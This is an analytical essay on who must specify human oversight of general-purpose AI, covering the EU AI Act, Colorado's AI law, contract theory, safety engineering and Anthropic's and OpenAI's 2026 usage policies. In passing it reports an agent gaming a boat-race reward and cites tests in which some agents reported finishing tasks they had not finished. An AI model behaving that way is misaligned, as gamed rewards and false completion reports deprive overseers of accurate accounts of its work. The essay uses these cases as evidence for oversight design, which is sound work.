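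Article 25(1)(c) of the EU AI Act makes a company a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk. If a chatbot already counts as intended for recruitment under paragraph 12, an employer who uses it for recruitment has not changed its purpose, so the duties remain with the chatbot's provider.

The Act's wording partly supports both sides. It defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and elsewhere in the draft guidelines the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose the provider has defined. This counts against the idea that users fix the purpose, except where Article 25 turns them into providers. However, Article 3(13) treats foreseeable uses outside the intended purpose as misuse, while paragraph 12 relies partly on foreseeability to include such uses in the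 intended purpose. A court might find that this stretches the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter.

Paragraph 12 applies to systems, so a company that only sells access to a model through an API does not become the provider of a high-risk system by doing so, no matter how broadly it advertises the model.

### Dates and missing guidance

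The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Model providers' duties kept their original dates, which the European Commission gives in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models released after this date |
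| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected them to have drafted their documentation already, and to have signed the Code or be complying in another way. The Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream developers, which could expose documentation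 that is too thin to use.

The guidance on high-risk systems is less advanced. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so paragraph 12 may still change. The same is true of the guidelines on Article 25, which the European Commission, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, promised to produce during 2026. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported the release of a draft template for the assessments of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers must make.

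### An employer who ranks candidates with a chatbot

Suppose a transport company in Lyon receives 80 applications for depot manager. A personnel officer pastes the CVs into a general chatbot, asks it to rank the ten best candidates, reads those ten CVs and interviews five people.

This use is in Annex III, which lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives some of the Commission's examples. A tool that ranks and filters candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. Checking an advertisement for discriminatory wording does not make a tool high-risk. A tool that drafts a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may be exempt, but it is high-risk if it also generates the qualifications.

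The system is still high-risk even though the officer makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking candidates by suitability is very likely profiling. The European Commission says a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring human involvement. Human oversight is one of the conditions for selling a high-risk system.

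Who has to design that oversight is less clear. It depends on how the provider presents the chatbot, and the answer would be different again if the company had bought a dedicated recruitment tool. The table follows the Commission's draft.

| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system | Source of the oversight design |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider promotes recruitment, or offers the chatbot for any task without consistent exclusions | The chatbot's provider | The chatbot's provider, with the employer carrying it out |
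| The chatbot's provider consistently excludes recruitment | Probably the employer, under Article 25 | The employer |
| A software company builds a recruitment tool on the model | The software company | The software company, with documentation from the model's provider |

In the first situation, the chatbot's provider would have to test how well it ranks CVs, report the results and specify the oversight. It might, for example, show each CV next to its place in the ranking, and run the request several times with the CVs in a different order. It would have to do similar work for every other use in Annex III that it had not excluded. Hacker and his colleagues criticised this burden in the Council's proposal, and few companies would accept it for a general-purpose chatbot. They would more likely exclude those uses or sell separate products for them.

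In the second situation, the transport company would probably become a provider even though it built nothing. It would need technical documentation, a risk-management system, an assessment of its own compliance and an entry in an EU database for a chatbot whose training data and internal tests it cannot see. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An original provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses therefore owes the transport company neither an oversight design nor the information needed to make one. This is close to what the AI Now Institute feared, although marketing that contradicts the exclusion would now count against the provider.

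A well-advised employer would stop using the chatbot for this purpose, but a less careful one might never learn that it had become a provider. It is also unclear whether typing a request into a chatbot "modifies" its intended purpose. The promised guidelines on Article 25 should clarify this.

The draft also gives chatbot providers a reason to be careful about publishing oversight instructions. Under paragraph 12, a usage policy that permits hiring decisions on condition that a human reviews them would be evidence that the provider intends that use. A provider could reduce its legal exposure by banning use of its chatbot for recruitment and saying nothing about how to review a ranking of candidates, as long as its marketing matched the ban. Employers who ignored the ban would then have no guidance. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating in the final text that safety advice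 about a use does not on its own make the use intended.

The third situation works best in theory, because the software company knows the use, controls the interface and can ask the model's provider specific questions. The employer must then follow the software company's instructions and assign a competent reviewer.

None of these high-risk duties applies before 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Chatbot companies often replace the underlying model, so they may soon lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change. Under the amended Act, the AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities remain responsible for outside deployers such as the transport company.

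### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 classified a system as high-risk if, once deployed, it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as employment, housing, lending or health care. The developer's stated purpose was not decisive. Developers of these systems had to tell deployers how they had evaluated the system, what its known limitations were, and how it should be "monitored by an individual" when it contributed to such a decision. Of the laws discussed here, this one came closest to explicitly requiring developers to provide instructions for human oversight.

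The Act suited companies that sell software for screening tenants or job candidates. The developer of a general-purpose model would have had more difficulty, because a customer's use could make the system high-risk after the sale. The Act required developers to state reasonably foreseeable uses, but a developer can hardly describe how to monitor a decision it has not thought of. Chatbots were exempt if their usage policy banned discriminatory and harmful content, but they lost the exemption if they made or substantially influenced a consequential decision. The transport company's ranking would therefore have fallen under the Act if the company had been in Denver.

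No developer had to write such a description. Legislators postponed the Act to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement, according to the legal news site LawFuel. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement that had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the repeal to complaints from the federal government and industry that the Act was too prescriptive.

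Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It relies mainly on notices, records and rights for the people affected instead, and keeps a role for human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

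The deployer must give a rejected applicant, within 30 days, a plain explanation of the decision and of the system's part in it. The applicant can also ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the deployer must provide these further details only to the extent that the developer supplied them.

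## Arguments for and against specifying oversight in advance

Colorado's repealed Act required developers to describe how a person should monitor a decision. The EU's AI Act requires this only of companies that have chosen a purpose for their system. The two laws differ on how much one party can usefully specify for a situation it has not seen, a question that economists, lawyers and safety engineers worked on long before general-purpose models existed.

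### Gaps in the contract

A usage policy is part of a contract, and contracts are incomplete. Hart's Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The contract may allow the mine to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn. The mine can charge heavily to switch to low-ash coal because the plant has no good alternative nearby.

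Sanford Grossman and Hart concluded in 1986 that the critical question about such a contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. They called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership, so the mine's owner chooses the coal unless the contract specifies otherwise. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to firms with many assets and workers. Applied to oversight instructions, the argument runs as follows:

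1. No contract can describe every situation in which people will use a general-purpose model.
2. Where the contract has no term for a situation, whoever controls the relevant asset decides.
3. The deployer controls the staff, deadlines and workplace on which human review depends.
4. In unforeseen uses, therefore, the deployer's choices determine the quality of the oversight, and the developer's wording does not.

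Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give good support for the first premise. They compare the reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, to a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. They explain that contracts are incomplete because people fail to think of some circumstances, find others too expensive to draft for, and leave out conditions that nobody could prove to a court. All three reasons apply to usage policies too. For example, it is very hard to prove whether a letting agent reviewed a ranking "meaningfully".

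The third premise is true of the review but not of the model, because a developer that sells API access can still withdraw it. A contract can tie that power to a measurable event. Hart describes venture capital contracts that give investors control of the board if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Similarly, a developer that makes planted-error tests a condition of access could suspend a company's use of the model for hiring if its reviewers miss more than a set share of the planted errors. The developer would not need to know anything about the jobs on offer, but it would need honest test results.

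Another objection to this conclusion is that existing rules and norms can fill gaps in a developer's policy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and culture supply terms that the parties to a contract never wrote. If a farmer promises to deliver peas on Tuesday and a hurricane destroys the crop, few people would read the promise literally. Similarly, a hospital pharmacy has professional rules for checking a prescription, even if the developer's policy omits them. A landlord with one flat has far fewer rules to fall back on, so a gap in the policy matters more.

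Hart's model is too optimistic in assuming that both parties can see what the contract left out and will bargain efficiently over it. An upstream developer may never learn that the gap exists, and the rejected tenant takes no part in the bargaining.

The theory is also disputed. VoxEU, an economics website, reports that Hart largely abandoned residual control rights in later work because of criticism from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They argued that parties who can foresee what various outcomes would be worth to them can write a contract that covers events they cannot describe. But a developer that has not thought of a use also cannot foresee how much harm a failure would do, so this argument is little help to it.

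### Facts that only the deployer has

The amount of human review needed depends on the number of decisions, the time each one needs, the staff available and the harm a mistake would cause. A model's developer usually knows none of these, so any precise requirement will be excessive for some customers and too weak for others.

Suppose a travel insurer uses a model to recommend whether to pay each of 2,000 claims a day. The number of reviewers the insurer needs is the number of claims reviewed each day, times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 480 minutes in an eight-hour day.

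| Method | Work per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim, five minutes each | 10,000 minutes | 21 |
| Every claim, 30 seconds each | 1,000 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| One claim in ten, five minutes each | 1,000 minutes | 2 or 3 |

These figures assume that reviewers work without a break. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the insurer would need 28 people for the five-minute reviews. A reviewer might be able to read a short claim and its receipts in five minutes, but thirty seconds is enough only to read the recommendation and perhaps notice an obvious error.

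The two faster methods take the same amount of staff time but find different things. If a five-minute review catches 80% of errors, reviewing a random tenth of the claims catches 8% of all errors. A quick look at every claim stops more errors only if it catches more than 8% of them. But the sample gives the insurer a fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, and a careful reviewer may notice that the model keeps rejecting claims with handwritten receipts.

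The insurer could follow an instruction to "review every output" with either 21 reviewers or two. The developer cannot sensibly set the time per decision, because five minutes each would take a landlord with six applications half an hour but would require the insurer to pay 21 salaries.

A developer that doesn't know how many claims there are can still require the insurer to make this calculation, record it, and not let the model handle more claims than its own staff can review. The insurer also needs information about the model from the developer. If tests show that the model often overlooks the last pages of a long file, a reviewer who doesn't know this may spend the five minutes on the wrong pages.

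### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks (2026) make a more fundamental objection in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, using the police as their example. With a narrow tool, such as a face matcher, the officer receives a score from a system with a known error rate and adds context the tool lacks, without having to repeat its calculation. But a general-purpose model that summarises evidence or assesses a risk does the officer's own analytical work.

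Relins and Birks argue that to find an error in the model's analysis, a reviewer must either know the right answer already or work it out. If she already knows it, the model has contributed nothing, and if she has to work it out, she repeats the work that the police bought the model to avoid. They conclude that a police force can get the full promised savings only by relaxing its oversight.

This is too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer can take much less time than finding it. Finding a relevant sentence in 300 pages of witness statements may take hours, but an officer can confirm in seconds that it appears on page 14. A summary with page references makes invented quotations easy to catch. It helps much less with omissions, because if the model left out a threat on page 212, someone has to read that page to find out. It also helps much less with misleading emphasis, and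 Relins and Birks rightly note that a text can mislead even if every statement in it is correct. They also cite Rein (2025), who found that code written by models often passed automatic tests but was still unfit for use.

The time saved also depends on how long proper checking takes. If an officer needs an hour to write a summary, the force saves 40 minutes when checking one takes 20 minutes, but only five when checking takes 55. Relins and Birks give conceptual reasons to expect long checking times but no measurements. A force could instead have the officer write the summary and the model look for omissions, which would save no time but might improve the summary.

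A developer could use this argument to write a better instruction, one that requires page references for every factual claim and tells deployers that the references do not protect against omissions. That would not satisfy Relins and Birks, who recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have developed suitable evaluation methods and gathered enough evidence about specific police tasks.

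The objection that developers cannot identify "high-stakes" uses in advance is harder to answer. A summary of an incident report may look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor might later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. The stakes depend on how the summary is used, which even the officer who requested it may not know. Policies that require review only for listed uses, or that exempt summaries, classify an output before anyone can know its consequences.

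### Rules and standards

A developer can respond to these problems by being less specific. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "a person must read every application before the landlord rejects anyone", from standards, such as "review whatever materially affects a person's rights". The standard describes a consequence, so it can cover uses that nobody thought to list. Suppose a housing association uses a model to decide which repairs to do first. The rule would not apply, because it covers only tenant selection, but a tenant without heating in January could clearly invoke the standard.

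Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write than standards, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to interpret, for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges their actions afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

Whether a specific rule is worth writing depends on how common the use is. If 10,000 landlords each spend four hours working out whether and how a general standard applies to them, they spend 40,000 hours in total, and the developer could have written a very good rule in much less time. If only three housing associations use a model to rank repairs, they spend 12 hours in total, and a special rule is probably not worth writing. This favours rules for common uses and a general standard for the rest, as some usage policies already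 do.

Standards work less well in a usage policy than in law. Courts publish their decisions, so a vague legal standard gradually becomes clearer. Unless a developer publishes examples of how it applies its policy, customers cannot learn from earlier cases. The deployer also decides whether the standard requires a review that it would have to pay for. An understaffed housing association, for example, has an incentive to conclude that the order of repairs is not "material" and so needs no review.

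Developers could reduce both problems by publishing worked examples and requiring deployers to record why they decided a use needed no review. An auditor could then compare the explanation with what happened to tenants.

### Assumptions of use

Safety engineers have a more exact method for parts that will go into unknown products. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The standard's guidance volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, gives examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component.

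The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and then designs and tests the part on that basis. Call these assumptions A and the promised behaviour G. The safety argument has three steps:

1. If A is true of the surroundings, the part will do G.
2. A is true in this vehicle.
3. Therefore, the part will do G in this vehicle.

The supplier must provide evidence that the part will work if certain assumptions hold, and the company that installs the part must provide evidence that they do hold. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the chipmaker Microchip's documentation, makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. If an assumption is false, the part may still work, but the supplier's evidence no longer shows that it will.

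In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues apply this method to software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, and reuse the software in two machines. Some assumptions must hold wherever the software is used, while others support extra guarantees only in certain settings. Test conditions also become assumptions, so a simulation result counts only where the simulated conditions apply. If an assumption fails, engineers can modify the software, replace it or redesign the system around it.

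A supplier can give precise instructions without knowing the final product if it states the assumptions behind them. Human review could be one of those assumptions. For example, a developer might state that its test results for translated medicine labels apply only if a pharmacist who reads both languages checks every dose against the original.

It is less clear what developers can guarantee about a language model in return. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) identifies the main obstacle, which is that the standard's process relies on engineers fully specifying what a component should do. A component that learns from examples has no such specification, because the examples are always incomplete. The paper recommends separate safety requirements for functions that engineers cannot specify, rather than banning them. The kind of failure also differs, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions,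 while a model that ranks the best tenant last may be working exactly as its developer built it.

Some guarantees are nevertheless realistic.

| Possible guarantee (G) | Assumption (A) | Can anyone offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a list containing each of six applicants once | The tool uses software that enforces this format | Yes, but the order may be wrong |
| The model will not change before a stated date | The customer selects that version | Yes, if the developer commits to it |
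| The tool makes no payment without a person's approval | Every payment passes through the approval step | Yes, usually the downstream developer |
| Fewer than 2% of summaries omit an important fact | The documents and prompts resemble those in the test | Only as an estimate |
| Every ranking is fair | People agree on what is fair | No |

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text and a filter that checks each output against a policy. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide, for any output, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for some policies that depend on whether a statement is true or on what a program will do when it runs.

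The proof does not show how often real filters make mistakes, and Amer and colleagues accept that an imperfect filter can be accurate enough to be useful. They recommend that such policies specify a tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the adversary it applies to. An upstream developer can measure error rates on its own test documents but does not know the customer's pattern of use.

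The deployer can fill this gap by running its own test. Suppose a police force compares 200 randomly chosen summaries with the original files and finds no important omissions. By a standard statistical approximation, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of summaries with important omissions is below 3/200, or 1.5%, provided that the checkers miss nothing and later files are similar. This also eases the dilemma that Relins and Birks describe, because officers redo the analysis for 200 files instead of every file, though they would have to repeat the test when the model changes.

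### Conditions on kinds of action

A developer can also base requirements for human review on what a system does. Deleting records, transferring money and signing contracts can be hard to undo in any industry, so the developer could require a person's approval for such actions without knowing the customer's business.

This approach has technical support. Amer and colleagues show that software can exactly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. Enforcing such a ban is easier than judging what effects a text will have. The person approving an action may still make a bad decision, but the system cannot act without their approval.

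Requiring human oversight of irreversible actions works best for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. It does little when a model only gives advice. For example, a model that ranks prospective tenants takes no irreversible action, because the landlord sends the rejection. The developer may also misjudge which actions are reversible. Deleting a file can be undone if there is a backup, and sending an email may be trivial or may reveal a patient's diagnosis.

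Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. By the end of the week, it has mostly turned away students who wanted supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. Having a person approve every reply would defeat the purpose of the agent, and no single reply would reveal the problem.

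Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory" oversight, in which the person responsible gives the agent a written agenda before it starts. The agenda has four kinds of content, which in this example might be:

- **Purposes:** keep the leader's calendar manageable and answer routine messages.
- **Limits on authority:** never forward an unpublished manuscript.
- **Considerations:** supervising students matters more than press interviews.
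- **Triggers for asking a person:** stop if the agent has declined three students in a week.

The leader later compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may realise only then that she never wrote down how much her students matter. The agenda can therefore be incomplete at the start, but it must allow exceptions, and revisions must reach the agent quickly. The agent's records must be short and clear enough for a person to read.

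This is a strong case for specifying oversight in advance, but mostly by the deployer, who knows about the students. Baum and colleagues leave open whether the agent's provider should supply a default agenda. The provider could sensibly supply general triggers, such as asking before any payment, and the deployer could add its own priorities. If the agent ignores a reasonable agenda because of a flaw in the system, Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable.

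Baum and colleagues recognise that paperwork such as agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control while changing nothing. They also cite tests of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. A leader who read only the agent's own reports would miss this. Baum and colleagues judge that current agents do not meet their conditions, and argue that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. Their analysis of responsibility covers only a single person in charge, so it would need more work before it applied to a company where several managers share an agent.

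### Deriving an instruction from the workplace

Software engineers write requirements for security and privacy before they build a product. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for human oversight. The method starts with how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see. The analyst then describes each person's authority and tasks, looks for mismatches, and writes requirements to correct them.

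In one example, a law firm uses an assistant that suggests changes to contracts. A paralegal must approve each change but cannot trace the reasons for it. The assistant must therefore show its sources and confidence for each suggestion, and the paralegal must check this evidence before approving. The assistant must also keep logs, which a senior lawyer audits periodically.

An upstream developer could not complete this analysis, because it does not know that the firm has given the job to a paralegal, but it could prepare part of it. Mao and colleagues provide a reusable table that combines four types of system with five human roles, from operator to auditor, and names a typical problem for each of the 20 combinations. None of the combinations depends on a particular industry, so a developer could publish an instruction for each one and let deployers find the one that matches their arrangement.

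An experiment gives a modest reason for optimism. Mao and colleagues asked 24 people, 17 of them computer science students, to write requirements for two medical documentation tools, using a conventional method for one tool and a new method for the other. Two experts then rated the documents on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced each one. The average consistency score was higher with the new method (4.46 versus 3.67), but the average completeness score was almost the same (3.67 versus 3.63).

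The participants mostly agreed that the new method was more complete, but the experts' scores barely support this. A structured form can evidently make people feel more thorough than they are. The experiment also assessed only the written requirements, and nobody used them to review a medical tool's output, so it does not show whether better requirements help reviewers catch more errors.

### What theory can settle

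Theory can identify who must supply the information for an instruction. For the travel insurer, the expected number of wrong decisions that get past the reviewers each day is:

N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of claims, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct. Only the insurer knows N. Both companies must help estimate e, because it depends on the model and on the insurer's prompts and claims. The developer can report how the model fails in general tests, but the insurer must measure how often it fails on real claims. The insurer must also measure d, using its own staff working at their usual speed. Claimants can help correct the estimates of e and d by pointing out errors that others missed.

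At 2,000 claims a day and an error rate of 2%, the model makes 40 wrong recommendations a day. If reviewers catch 80% of them, eight get through, and if they catch 10%, 36 do. The theories explain why reviewers might catch few errors, for example because they have too little time or cannot see the original documents. But the theories cannot predict whether reviewers will catch 10% or 80%, or how many insurers will follow the instruction at all.

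## What usage policies say about human review

Two large upstream developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, rewrote their requirements for human review in late 2026. Anthropic's new usage policy took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's on 20 November. Both companies require a person to check the model's work before it seriously affects someone. Anthropic lists the uses that require review, while OpenAI describes the kind of effect that requires it and gives examples. The wording is good evidence of what each company asks of its customers, but not of what those customers do.

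### Anthropic's qualified person

Anthropic's main requirement is that when a customer uses Claude to produce a recommendation in one of eleven areas, a qualified person must review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. The reviewer must have authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy.

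In its usage policy, Anthropic specifies four of the six parts of a complete instruction: who reviews, what they review, when, and with what authority. It doesn't specify what information the reviewer must have or what standard to apply.

Customers must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, that AI helped to produce it. They do not have to name Claude or Anthropic. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate or biased outputs by email, but a rejected tenant who knows only that AI was involved cannot tell which developer to write to.

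The eleven areas are more specific than their titles suggest.

| Area | Examples of recommendations that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights or legal matter; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | A diagnosis; starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment |
| Finance | Recommending particular investments to someone; advice on their taxes |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or limiting a loan; assessing creditworthiness |
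| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim; cancelling cover |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking applications to rent or buy; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Ranking candidates; setting pay or shifts; disciplining or dismissing workers |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that decide admission or a licence; findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Priority in triage or on a waiting list; eligibility for treatment |
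| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, and the amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | The outcome of a civil case; asylum, immigration and citizenship |

A university that uses Claude to mark entrance essays therefore needs a human reviewer, but a teacher who uses it to mark an ordinary school essay does not. The list omits decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence because Anthropic bans using Claude for them, even with a reviewer.

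### What Anthropic exempts

The requirement does not cover every conversation about health or money. Anthropic exempts general information that is not about one person's circumstances, explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already made, and business operations that do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

Customers can also skip the review when the model applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the person. A landlord might, for example, use a model to reject everyone who earns less than three times the rent. That comparison takes no judgement, but the model may first have to work out a self-employed applicant's income from irregular invoices. The policy doesn't specify whether that step counts as judgement, so it is unclear whether anyone has to review the application.

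Another exemption covers decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual. Where the law permits, a customer needs no human review to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, admit someone to a healthcare programme, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial payment or an approval with conditions still needs a reviewer.

Exempting favourable decisions from review could save a great deal of work. If the travel insurer's model recommends full payment for 1,600 of the day's 2,000 claims, reviewers have to read only the other 400. At five minutes each, that takes five full-time reviewers instead of 21. The arrangement is sensible because the insurer bears the loss from a mistaken payment, and reviewers still check the refusals, where a mistake would cost the traveller money. It is less safe for public benefits, because an agency that pays someone by mistake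 may later demand the money back, so a decision that seemed favourable can harm a family that has already spent the money on rent.

Housing is not among the exempt decisions. In any case, a ranking can hardly be wholly favourable when it puts one applicant above another.

### Machines that act without approval

The requirements for physical equipment are new in 2026. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's outputs without a person approving them and could do one of six things:

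- move through a space where people may be present
- apply enough force to injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body, for instance by adjusting a drug dose
- control safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- run an industrial process in which a fault could hurt workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop, or hold a safe state, when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost. The equipment itself or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force, temperature, dose and so on, whatever the model outputs.

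This last requirement is the strongest in the policy because it works even when nobody is watching. A separate controller on a pump, for example, can block an excessive dose. Anthropic lets the customer, who knows the equipment, choose the limits. It does not say how many machines one person may supervise, or whether "able to observe" means watching a screen or having an app on a phone beside the bed.

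These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment carries them out. Consumer and household devices are also exempt if they stay within the manufacturer's built-in safety limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

### How Anthropic's clause changed

The first version of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from making automated decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing. It did not specify whether a decision still counted as automated if a person approved it. The policy allowed businesses to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice only if a qualified professional reviewed the content first.

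The 2024 version replaced most of these bans with conditions. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. The company required professional review of advice and decisions about individuals in seven high-risk areas, including insurance, hiring and housing. For other content, it described human review as "strongly encouraged but not mandatory".

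| In force from | Uses that needed review | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Legal, medical and financial advice to consumers | A qualified professional in the field |
| June 2024 | Advice and decisions about individuals in seven areas | A qualified professional in the field |
| September 2025 | The same areas, but only for consumer-facing outputs | A qualified professional in the field |
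| November 2026 | Recommendations in eleven areas; separate controls for six kinds of physical action | A qualified person with authority to change the output |

A comparison of the policy texts suggests that the latest changes are larger than Anthropic says. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of them as clarifications. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), a German guide for product teams, likewise reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties stay the same and only their scope becomes more precise.

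The reviewer no longer has to be a "professional", which makes the requirement easier to meet in fields such as housing that have few formal qualifications. However, the review must now be meaningful and the reviewer must have real authority. The 2025 clause, preserved in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, contained neither condition.

The disclosure requirement has also become broader. In 2025 customers had to disclose the use of AI only if they presented the model's outputs directly to individuals. Under the current policy, a tenant whom a landlord rejects on the basis of an AI ranking must be told that AI was used, even if she never saw the ranking. A software company that sells rankings to landlords can no longer rely on the 2025 exception for dealings between businesses.

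The 2025 policy required publishers that generate and publish articles automatically to have them reviewed, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that this requirement has been removed. Rijo also notes that Anthropic used to reserve the right to restrict a customer's access if it "learned" of a violation, and can now act if it suspects one. This could matter for human review in particular, because a developer that cannot see the review can rarely do more than suspect that it was skipped.

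Cornelißen points out that once such a clarification makes a duty explicit, a company's customers and its own lawyers can hold the company to it. The clause could therefore have some effect even where Anthropic never checks compliance.

### OpenAI's broader standard

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers any step that materially affects someone's safety, rights, access to essential services or other important interests, whether the step is a decision, a payment or a form that an agent submits. The list of sensitive areas is open-ended (it begins with "such as") and includes housing, employment, insurance, medicine and critical infrastructure.

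The words "such as" are new. The October 2025 version, reproduced on the website Practice Source, prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" and then listed thirteen areas, so a customer with an unlisted use could argue that the rule did not apply. That argument is now much weaker, although the customer could still dispute whether an unlisted area is "sensitive".

The change from decisions to actions suits AI agents. An agent that files a benefits claim for someone may not have decided anything, but a wrong figure in the form can still cost that person money. OpenAI had already issued narrower guidance for its own agent in *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which told users not to automate decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement, and not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions at all.

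OpenAI gives far less detail than Anthropic about the review itself. Its policy does not define "human review", so the reviewer needs no particular training and no stated authority to change the result. The clause also does not require customers to tell the person affected that AI was involved.

A separate rule bars customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In 2025 the rule prohibited the "provision" of such advice, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The new wording makes it clearer that the duty falls on companies that offer tools, not on someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

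OpenAI's policy leaves open what involvement is "appropriate". Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that tells customers whether they can combine two medicines. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person would have to review each personal recommendation before the customer sees it, which defeats the purpose of a chatbot. Under OpenAI's policy, the chain could argue that pharmacists are appropriately involved if they write the chatbot's instructions, test it and read a sample of conversations each week. That might be a reasonable way to run the service, but the chain could make the same argument if a pharmacist had only lent the project their name and attended one meeting.

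### Thirty developers in 2024

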